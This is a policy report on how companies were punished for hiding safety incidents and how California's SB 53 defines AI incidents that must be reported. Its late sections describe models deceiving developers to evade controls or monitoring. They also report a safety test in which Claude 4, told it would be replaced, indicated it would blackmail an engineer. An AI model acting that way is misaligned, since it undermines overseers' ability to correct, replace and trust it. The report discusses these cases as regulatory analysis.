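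The trial never took place. On May 29, 2025, under a new administration, the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets the total penalty at $487.2 million, half of which Boeing had already paid in 2021. The company also had to put $444.5 million into a fund for the families and spend at least $455 million on its compliance, quality and safety programs, including money spent since July 2024. Fortune (2025) put the new commitments at $1.1 billion, or about 1.7% of Boeing's 2024 revenue.

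A penalty of $487.2 million is twice the estimated gain, so on the department's figures it would deter a company that saw at least an even chance of having to pay. The department doubled the gain and called the result the legal maximum, but federal law also allows a fine of up to twice the loss that a crime causes. The families' lawyers had counted the loss from the deaths and put the maximum at almost $25 billion.

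For two years, the agreement requires Boeing to promptly tell the department about any evidence or allegation that its staff defrauded a government agency or an airline customer. When the term ends, Boeing's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that it has done so, and a knowingly false certificate would be a crime. SB 53 doesn't require an equivalent certificate, though one would give a particular executive a personal reason to ask whether the company had reported everything.

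The Justice Department listed seven considerations behind its deal with Boeing, including the seriousness of the offense, improvements at the company, closer FAA oversight and the money for the families. None concerned jobs, suppliers, exports or defense contracts. Boeing had good reason to fear a conviction, since agencies can exclude a company convicted of a felony from federal contracts, and in March 2025 the government had chosen Boeing to build its next fighter jet, the F-47. Nothing on the public record connects that decision with the settlement. There is much less evidence that Boeing's importance affected the outcome than there is for HSBC, where letters and emails show who warned whom.

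O'Connor's opinion is unusual because he granted the government's request to dismiss the criminal case against Boeing while rejecting most of its reasons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dated November 6, notes that the Justice Department argued in 2024 that Boeing could not repair its culture without an independent monitor, but a year later accepted a consultant whom Boeing would choose. O'Connor called the department's claim that it might lose at trial "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession to every element of the crime.

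The government had pointed out that a jury acquitted one of Boeing's technical pilots in 2022. O'Connor answered that the pilot's defense, that he was a scapegoat for the company's wider failures, was consistent with the case against Boeing. No other individual was charged over the MAX.

He dismissed the charge anyway because precedent gave him almost no room to refuse. A judge in that circuit must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith, and may refuse a dismissal only if something other than the public interest clearly motivated them. His examples of improper motives included a bribe, a wish to attend a social event and personal dislike of a victim. A judge who only thinks the deal is bad has to approve the dismissal. In a federal case against an AI company, a court would be a weak check on prosecutors who decided to drop the charges.

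The families asked the Fifth Circuit to set aside both agreements, and on March 31, 2026, it refused. It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had freed the government from it. The court found that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied the families' right to confer about the second agreement, and it held that the victims' rights law did not let it review the merits of the dismissal. The judges also rejected the families' concern that the second agreement was unenforceable. In their reading, the department can still bring the old charge if Boeing breaches again.

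Paul Cassell, a law professor who represented many of the families, complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the Fifth Circuit had called the challenge premature in 2023 and now called it too late. *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the families asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave corporate defendants a "mootness" loophole. The court denied the request on May 22, 2026, while issuing an amended opinion, and its judgment took effect on June 18, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. That page, updated on July 24, lists no later step.

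Private lawsuits continued because the 2025 agreement forbids Boeing to use payments from the fund as a defense against other claims. Divided equally, the fund provides about $1.3 million for each person who died. An Illinois federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim, a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. A Delaware court dismissed a suit by shareholders who tried to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the safety failures behind the Alaska Airlines blowout, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

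### PG&E, a company California could not close

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to about 16 million Californians, most of whom have no alternative. Since 2010 prosecutors have convicted it twice, once in federal court and once in state court, and it kept operating both times.

On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipe failed at a bad weld on a stretch that the company's records described as seamless. Federal rules required PG&E to gather what it knew about its older pipes, identify the dangerous ones and test them with suitable methods. Prosecutors argued that it had knowingly avoided this because the proper tests were expensive. They also charged it with obstructing the federal accident investigation. In 2011 PG&E had given investigators a document describing its practice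 of overlooking certain excess pressures in its pipes, then tried to withdraw it, saying it was an unapproved draft. The jury concluded that the company had followed the practice.

The indictment exposed PG&E to a fine of up to $562 million, which was twice the amount prosecutors said it had gained and about 40% of its 2016 profit. On August 2, 2016, while the jury was deliberating, prosecutors dropped their request for that fine and gave no public explanation. A week later the jury convicted PG&E of five violations of pipeline safety law and one count of obstruction. Without the larger fine, the judge could impose at most $500,000 a count. In January 2017 he fined PG&E the full $3 million, equal to about an hour and a half of its revenue, and added five years of probation, an outside monitor and 10,000 hours of community service.

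The state had already imposed a much larger penalty without a criminal case. In 2015 the California Public Utilities Commission, which sets PG&E's prices, penalized the company $1.6 billion for the same explosion, more than its profit for the previous year. The penalty included a $300 million fine, $850 million that shareholders had to spend on pipeline safety, and $400 million returned to customers. Like the Federal Reserve with Wells Fargo, the commission already regulated the company and could design a penalty that kept the service running.

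PG&E was still on federal probation in November 2018, when a worn hook on one of its transmission lines broke and started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E faced about $30 billion in claims from this and earlier fires and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. The district attorney of Butte County, an elected local prosecutor, brought the criminal case. On June 16, 2020, the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. It left bankruptcy two weeks later, after agreeing to pay fire victims $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares.

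The state conviction involved many more deaths than the federal one but produced almost the same fine, about $3.5 million, because California law also capped the fine per count. Neither prosecution sent anyone to prison. Federal probation gave a judge continuing power over PG&E, and William Alsup, the second judge to oversee it, used that power to question the company about its power lines for years. He called PG&E "a continuing menace to California" when the probation ended in January 2022.

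The state case did show that a local prosecutor could convict a company the whole state depended on. At the time, the governor and legislature were working to keep PG&E solvent, and lawmakers created a fund to help utilities pay for future fires. In 2020 the utilities commission approved a $200 million fine over the fires but permanently suspended the fine because of PG&E's bankruptcy. Other county prosecutors accepted money instead of convictions, with six counties settling over two more fires for $55 million in 2022 and Shasta County settling manslaughter charges for $50 million in 2023. SB 53 gives county prosecutors no comparable power.

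### When silence itself is the offense

Prosecutors charged GM, Toyota and Boeing with fraud, so they had to show deception. Vehicle safety law makes it a crime to mislead NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone, but missing the reporting deadline leads only to civil penalties. Under consumer product law, which is stricter, a company that learns of a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours. Knowingly and willfully failing to report is a crime, and the executives responsible can be sentenced to up to five years in prison.

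Gree, a Chinese manufacturer of air conditioners, sold millions of dehumidifiers in the United States that could overheat and catch fire. Prosecutors said the Gree companies knew of the defect by September 2012 but kept selling the dehumidifiers for months without reporting it. In 2016 Gree paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million, then the legal maximum. In October 2021 the parent company and its Hong Kong affiliate accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, and the American subsidiary, Gree USA, agreed to plead guilty. The group agreed to pay $91 million, about 0.4% of its annual revenue. This was the first corporate criminal case for failing to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

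Prosecutors also charged two executives and part owners of Gree USA, Charley Loh and Simon Chu. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted both of failing to report, the first such conviction of individuals, but acquitted them of wire fraud. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38.

Peloton, an American maker of exercise equipment, faced only a civil case. From December 2018 it received reports that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people, pets and objects under the rear of the machine. By the time it reported to the CPSC in March 2021, it knew of more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child and 13 injuries. It recalled the treadmill that May, after publicly resisting the agency's warnings. In January 2023 it agreed to pay $19.065 million, of which about $16 million was for the late report and the rest for distributing recalled machines. The total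 penalty was 0.5% of its revenue in a year when it lost $2.8 billion.

The table compares each penalty with the company's revenue for its last full financial year.

| Company and year | Who acted | Penalty | Share of revenue | Individuals convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2014 | NHTSA | $35 million | 0.02% | None |
| Toyota, 2014 | Federal prosecutors | $1.2 billion | 0.5% | None |
| GM, 2015 | Federal prosecutors | $900 million | 0.6% | None |
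| PG&E, 2015 | State utility regulator | $1.6 billion | 9% | None |
| PG&E, 2017 | Federal court | $3 million | 0.02% | None |
| PG&E, 2020 | State court | $3.5 million | 0.02% | None |
| Boeing, 2021 | Federal prosecutors | $243.6 million | 0.4% | None |
| Gree, 2021 | Federal prosecutors | $91 million | 0.4% | Two |
| Peloton, 2023 | CPSC | $19.065 million | 0.5% | None |

Boeing, Gree and Peloton paid nearly the same share of their revenue, although Boeing's revenue was more than twice Gree's and about sixteen times Peloton's. The payments alone are not evidence that the authorities were gentler with the largest company, but Peloton paid for a late report and Boeing for a fraud that preceded 346 deaths. The clearest difference is in who went to prison. The only executives imprisoned in these cases ran a small American distributor, while prosecutors deferred the charges against its multinational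 parent.

Company size may not be why Loh and Chu were convicted. American courts could reach them but had no practical way to reach Gree's managers in China. The two men were also close enough to the decision for a jury to see who had kept silent, which is harder to prove in a company with more than 100,000 employees. Peloton was far smaller than Boeing, and none of its executives faced charges. The comparison covers few companies, and their cases fell under different laws, so it suggests at most that executives of small firms are easier to convict when the law makes silence a crime. SB 53 provides only civil penalties for a missed report, so California could not prosecute an AI executive for that alone.

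## Technology companies that hid incidents, 2016 to 2025

In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, former security chief of the ride-hailing company Uber, of hiding a huge data theft from the government. Uber operated in dozens of countries, whereas the only people convicted in the Gree case ran a small firm. Prosecutors never charged Uber itself.

### Uber and its security chief

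In 2014 a hacker found a login key that an Uber employee had accidentally left in public code and used it to download records on about 50,000 drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices deceptive business practices, began investigating Uber's data security. In May 2015 it ordered Uber to describe every breach, including any new ones that occurred before Uber had fully answered the order. Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had joined Uber in April 2015, testified to the FTC under oath on November 4, 2016.

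Ten days later a hacker emailed him to say that Uber's database had been copied. According to facts Uber later agreed with the Justice Department, Sullivan's team established within about a day that the intruders had some 600,000 drivers' license numbers. The intruders had also taken other data, for a total of about 57 million user records. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty program, which rewards outside researchers for reporting security flaws. The program's policy described using a key to copy user data as "not cool". In return for the money, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Uber paid them before it knew who they were.

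Sullivan also kept the breach from Uber's own lawyers. In December 2016, the lawyers handling the FTC case, unaware of the breach, told the agency that Uber had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. The stolen backup was newer than that and unencrypted. In April 2017 they asked the FTC to close its investigation, in a letter that Sullivan had read and approved. The FTC refused, but that August, more than two years into the investigation, it announced a settlement without knowing of the second breach.

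The breach became public because Uber's management changed. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in late summer 2017, asked Sullivan what had happened, and Sullivan's account left out the theft of the data. After further investigation, Khosrowshahi fired him and announced the breach on November 21, a year after it happened.

State officials imposed the only large penalty. Every state had a law requiring companies to notify people whose data had been stolen, and in September 2018 all 50 states and the District of Columbia settled with Uber for $148 million. That was about 1.9% of its 2017 revenue, a larger share than GM, Toyota or Boeing paid to federal prosecutors. California helped lead the case and kept $26 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with States for $148M Over Failure to Disclose Data Breach* (2018). The FTC replaced its first settlement with a stricter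 one that requires Uber to report future breaches, but it collected no fine. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an existing order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, called the agency's action "lax" in *Following Lax FTC Action, State AGs Fine Uber $148 Million* (2018).

Federal prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement with Uber in July 2022, shortly before Sullivan's trial. Under it, Uber accepted responsibility for its employees' concealment, paid nothing and received no outside monitor. Prosecutors said they agreed because the new management had disclosed the breach, strengthened compliance and cooperated, and because Uber had already settled with the FTC and the states. They did not mention Uber's size or the effect of a conviction on its drivers. The agreement was to last until a year after the trial court's judgment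 in Sullivan's case. It also required Uber to hand over documents and help produce witnesses against him, and this help was part of the reason prosecutors did not charge the company.

Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, rejected that argument in *USA v. Sullivan* (2025). It noted that Uber admittedly had such a duty, and held that a person who willfully causes a company to break one can be guilty of obstruction. The court also upheld his conviction for misprision, the crime of concealing a felony that somebody else committed, and rejected his claim that the hackers' contract had made their intrusion legal after the fact. It first ruled in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for June 29.

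It is less clear why prosecutors charged no one at Uber except Sullivan. Massachusetts alleged that Uber had concealed the breach "at the direction of its top executives" (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber*, 2018). Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, learned of the breach within hours, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. At the sentencing in May 2023, the judge, William Orrick, called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he faced no charges. The prosecutor declined to answer. The most likely explanation is that prosecutors had stronger evidence against Sullivan, whose own words proved what he knew. He had testified to the FTC, approved the letter and edited the summary for the new chief executive.

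Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. Judge Orrick gave Sullivan three years of probation and a $50,000 fine. He said Sullivan was getting a break because the case was the first of its kind, and that others should expect time in custody. Orrick had received 186 letters supporting Sullivan, one signed by more than 50 security chiefs, some of whom feared prosecution for doing their jobs. Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the case had also pushed companies toward disclosure.

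If a manager at an AI company hid an incident in which a model deceived the company's engineers, and did so before any agency asked about it, the manager would probably not have broken either law. Obstruction required a federal proceeding that was already open, and misprision required a felony, which the hackers had committed. A model can deceive engineers without anyone committing a felony.

### Cruise and the suspended permit

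Cruise, a robotaxi company that GM mostly owned, reported a crash on time but left out the most important fact, that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies that run automated vehicles to report certain crashes. In 2023 they had one day to do so and had to send an update on the tenth day. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

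Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they tried to show a recording, but the part with the dragging did not play. That day Cruise sent the agency the full video and filed a written report that omitted the dragging, although the form asked for "post-crash details". The ten-day report omitted it too. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first filed a complete report on November 3 and later amended its reports on four earlier, minor crashes because they lacked necessary details.

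A Cruise representative also left out the dragging in a phone call to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E and licenses passenger services, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars, said in its suspension order that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video.

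Four authorities punished the company.

| Authority | Time after the crash | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| DMV | 3 weeks | Suspension of driverless permits, with no end date |
| CPUC | Nearly 9 months | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Nearly 12 months | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | 13 months | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

Cruise's penalties came to $2.1 million, about six and a half minutes of GM's 2023 revenue. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000. The CPUC asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, the $7,500 daily fine for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story, and Cruise agreed. Claims Journal (2024) described the $112,500 as the most the commission could impose. SFist (2024) reported that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation.

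The suspension mattered far more than the fines. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave as its main grounds that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV suspended the permits immediately, without a trial, and refused to restore them until Cruise satisfied the department. Cruise could still test cars in California with a driver aboard, but it stopped driverless service across the country and recalled its fleet. It fired nine executives and paid the injured woman $8 million.

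In December 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). GM (2024) gave as its reasons the time and resources the business would still need, and Reuters also quoted it citing growing competition. Cruise was losing money before the crash, so the suspension may not have been the deciding factor. But it kept Cruise from running a driverless service in California for more than a year, while its main rival, Waymo, continued to operate.

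A suspension, like Wells Fargo's asset cap, costs a company more when its business is more valuable. It also takes effect early, while the company still hopes to profit from the product.

AI developers need no permit, so the state would have to sue and win a court order to make a developer withdraw a model. The Cruise case was also unusually easy for the regulator because a woman had been injured, there was a recording, and the DMV learned within weeks that the account it had was incomplete. Few people relied on Cruise's several hundred cars, and San Franciscans could take another taxi. If millions of people and businesses used a suspended AI model for their work, the state would face fears of disruption like those that protected HSBC's charter. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies.

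### Facebook's $5 billion settlement

The FTC's July 2019 settlement with Facebook tested whether a very large fine could substitute for a suspension. The agency could seek penalties that it could not seek against Uber because Facebook was already under a 2012 FTC order.

The case began with an incident that Facebook kept from its users. A researcher's personality quiz collected data on the people who took it and on their friends, as many as 87 million people, and he passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted, but it told the affected users only in 2018, after newspapers exposed it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) separately charged that for more than two years Facebook's filings had presented such misuse to investors as a hypothetical risk, when the company knew it had happened.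 Facebook paid $100 million to settle that charge.

The FTC's complaint was mainly about broken promises. The 2012 order barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far users could control their information. The agency alleged that Facebook told people they could limit posts to friends but still shared those posts with apps the friends used, and that it policed app developers poorly. It also alleged that Facebook targeted advertisements using phone numbers that people had provided for account security.

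The $5 billion penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. As a share of revenue, it matched California's penalty on PG&E and was about 15 times what GM paid to prosecutors. Facebook had warned investors in April that it expected to pay between $3 billion and $5 billion. Its share price rose 1.8% on July 12, when newspapers reported that the commissioners had approved the deal. The rise added roughly $10 billion to the company's value, twice the fine. A single day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors had feared something worse than a fine, such as limits on how Facebook used data.

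The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The majority argued that the agency was unlikely to win as much in court. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that the settlement left Facebook's business model intact and gave its executives broad immunity, and that the company might have gained more from the violations than it paid. Rebecca Slaughter also dissented, and would have taken both Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, to court. Shareholders later sued, alleging among other things that the directors had overpaid to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. In 2025 he and other current and former directors and officers agreed to settle the suit for $190 million.

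The settlement requires Facebook to document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and send the record to the FTC within 30 days of discovering it. Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company's privacy program complies with the order, and a false certification can lead to civil and criminal penalties. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then renamed Meta, of violating the new order as well, which Meta denied.

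### The 72-hour rule in Europe

Data breach laws are the closest legal model for AI incident reporting, and the European Union's is the strictest widely applied one. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company must tell its national regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

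The fine for not reporting can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For Meta in 2023, 2% was about $2.7 billion. The EU's AI Act also ties its fines to revenue.

The fines regulators have actually imposed for late reports are tiny by comparison. Most of the large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most of the important cases against them. In December 2020 it fined Twitter, the first time it had fined one of these companies for a late report. A fault in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private posts public. By January 3, 2019, staff at the American parent had recognized that this might be a reportable breach, but because of an internal lapse the Irish subsidiary did not learn of it until January 7. The subsidiary reported it the next day. The commission ruled that the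 subsidiary should have known by January 3, so a company cannot extend the deadline by passing news slowly between its own offices. This principle could matter when California has to decide when an AI developer "discovered" an incident.

Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000, about 0.02% of the company's annual revenue, for both the delay and poor records. It had first proposed between €135,000 and €275,000. Regulators in other countries objected, and Germany's suggested roughly €7 million to €22 million. The board of national regulators then told Ireland to raise the amount. Other countries have also imposed small fines for lateness. The Dutch regulator fined the travel site Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late.

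In December 2024, Ireland fined Meta €251 million over a breach that had happened six years earlier. In 2018, hackers had exploited a flaw in Facebook to gain access to about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in Europe. Ireland imposed €240 million of the fine for designing the product without adequate protection. The other €11 million, about 45 minutes of Meta's revenue, was for reporting failures: €8 million for leaving information out of the breach report and €3 million for failing to document the facts.

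Such delay is common. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, an advocacy group, found in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (2021) that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The count covers all kinds of privacy cases, and complex ones take time, but in the law's first years companies could expect any punishment to come slowly. Critics suspect that Ireland's regulator is gentle because the country's public finances depend heavily on taxes from a few multinational companies. Its later fines of €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023 and €530 million against TikTok in 2025 count against this suspicion, though both were for transferring data abroad, not for concealing an incident.

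Nobody knows how many breaches go unreported, but comparing countries gives a clue. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Data Breach Survey* of January 2020 counted more than 40,000 notifications in the Netherlands since the GDPR took effect and fewer than 2,000 in Italy, which has over three times as many people. Dutch companies had been under a national reporting law since 2016. Differences in security could hardly explain a gap that wide, so many Italian organizations were probably not reporting. The comparison does not show whether the largest companies were among them, but it suggests that reporting can vary widely with local habits and enforcement, even under the same legal duty and maximum fine.

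### SolarWinds and Tesla

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to punish a company's silence about security risks as fraud on investors. SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software that government agencies and large firms use to manage their networks. Hackers working for Russian intelligence hid malicious code in its updates, and as many as 18,000 customers installed it before the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's defenses and understated known risks.

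In July 2024 Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about what the company told investors after the attack. He reasoned that the SEC was judging the company's early statements with hindsight. He allowed the claim that a security statement on the company's website had been misleading before the attack. In November 2025 the SEC, under new leadership, dropped the rest of the case, saying that it was using its discretion. The change of administration probably made this easier, but the court had already removed the part of the case closest to a failure to report.

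The SEC had more success with smaller claims. In October 2024 four technology companies, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, paid almost $7 million in total to settle charges that they had played down how the same attack affected them. Since December 2023 listed companies have also had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. As with GM's defects, the deadline runs from the company's own decision, although the SEC's rule requires that decision "without unreasonable delay". Neither this rule nor the fraud laws behind the SolarWinds case would do much to expose an incident at a privately held AI developer, which files no regular public reports.

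Tesla is subject to the same NHTSA crash-reporting order as Cruise. The order required Tesla to report crashes within one or five days of learning of them. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that the fault had been fixed. NHTSA set out to verify that explanation and to check whether the reports contained all the required data and whether other crashes had gone unreported.

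The rules were loosening at the time. Tesla had objected to the order, and in December 2024 Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was then one of Trump's closest advisers. NHTSA kept the order, but in June 2025 it extended the one-day deadline to five days and exempted some crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems, the kind Tesla sells most. The changes also benefited other carmakers, and NHTSA said they removed unnecessary burdens.

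In one fatal crash, a private lawsuit uncovered more than the reporting order did. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides, in Florida and badly injured her boyfriend. The car had sent a record of the collision to Tesla's servers. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the data, until their expert recovered evidence of it from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict was more than 100 times what Cruise paid all its regulators and prosecutors combined, but it came six years after the crash and depended on a victim's family who already knew which car to examine.

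## How American states wrote AI reporting duties, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, California legislators first tried to make developers of the most powerful AI models report dangerous incidents. Their bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, even if it had hurt nobody. They would also have needed outside auditors, safeguards in place before training began, and the ability to shut down a dangerous model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the successor bill. The attorney general could have demanded unredacted copies of their safety records.

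SB 1047 also tied its penalties to the cost of training the model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. Because the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million, the maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, and $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction.

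The technology industry fought the bill. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, counted 165 companies and organizations on record against it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress argued that its liability rules would stifle small companies. Opponents also warned that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products, a claim that Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, shared the industry's worry about innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

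Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was being used in risky settings. But he also wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He then asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. Their June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices but have to disclose them, report incidents and let outsiders check. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on that advice.

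### What a developer has to report under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
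- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

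Only SB 53's deception clause covers an event that has not yet done any harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, the developer does not have to report the theft. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, told the San Francisco Public Press that such a theft should be a "huge red flag" because it makes the entire model insecure. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said that a thief with full control of the model can remove its safeguards through training. The $1 billion threshold leaves a similar gap. If an AI agent broke into hospital computers on its own and did $900 million of damage, but injured nobody and did not deceive its developer, SB 53 would not require a report.

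The exclusion of evaluations means that developers do not have to report ordinary safety tests, in which they deliberately tempt their models to misbehave. In one test described in the committee's analysis, Anthropic told its Claude 4 model that an engineer who was having an affair was about to replace it, and the model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer. If developers had to report every such result, real incidents would be hard to find among the staged ones. But the exclusion covers only a test "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model deceived its developer during a test of its programming skill, the exclusion would not clearly apply, and the company would be the first to decide whether it did.

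The 15-day report needs to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. Business groups complained that a company might not know all the facts in 15 days, but the law lets it file an amended report later. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law does not require that warning to go to Cal OES.

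Legislators kept the reports out of the public records because they found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Large developers must also send Cal OES a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Officials who compared these summaries with the incident reports might notice that a developer had failed to report an incident, which the state has few other ways to discover without a whistleblower.

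### Who can punish a missed report

Cal OES receives the reports, but only the attorney general can sue. An earlier draft would have sent the reports straight to the attorney general, according to a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, the attorney general depends on Cal OES to notice that a report is late or incomplete and pass the matter on.

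California did not expect to spend much on enforcement. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the vote of the full Assembly, put Cal OES's running costs under the bill in the low millions of dollars a year. If the state's Department of Justice hired staff to bring cases, it might need "the low hundreds of thousands of dollars at a minimum", which would pay for one or two lawyers, fewer than the bill's opponents could easily hire.

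The fine can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Unlike the penalty for withholding clinical trial results, it does not grow by the day. A court may consider a long delay, but the maximum is the same whether a company reports a day late or never. Once the deadline has passed, a company therefore has little financial reason to report.

The attorney general could probably find more than one violation in a concealed incident. SB 53 also penalizes a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or sends the state a deficient document. A company that hid an incident might do all three and also miss the reporting deadline, which would bring the maximum penalty to about $4 million. SB 53 does not provide for an injunction against a developer that fails to report, but it leaves the remedies in other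 laws intact, so the attorney general might seek one under California's general ban on unlawful business practices.

The incident report is confidential, but a complaint filed in court is normally public, so a developer hiding an embarrassing event might fear the complaint more than the fine. This gives the attorney general some leverage that the cap on fines does not limit, provided that somebody tells the office about the incident.

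SB 53 also lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rule. The federal reporting standards must be substantially equivalent or stricter, and the document must be meant to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then complies with SB 53 by doing so. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks SB 53, and California can sue. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in a California court. But the federal rule does not have to require developers to send reports to California, so the attorney general could be responsible for punishing a developer for not filing reports that the state never expected to receive.

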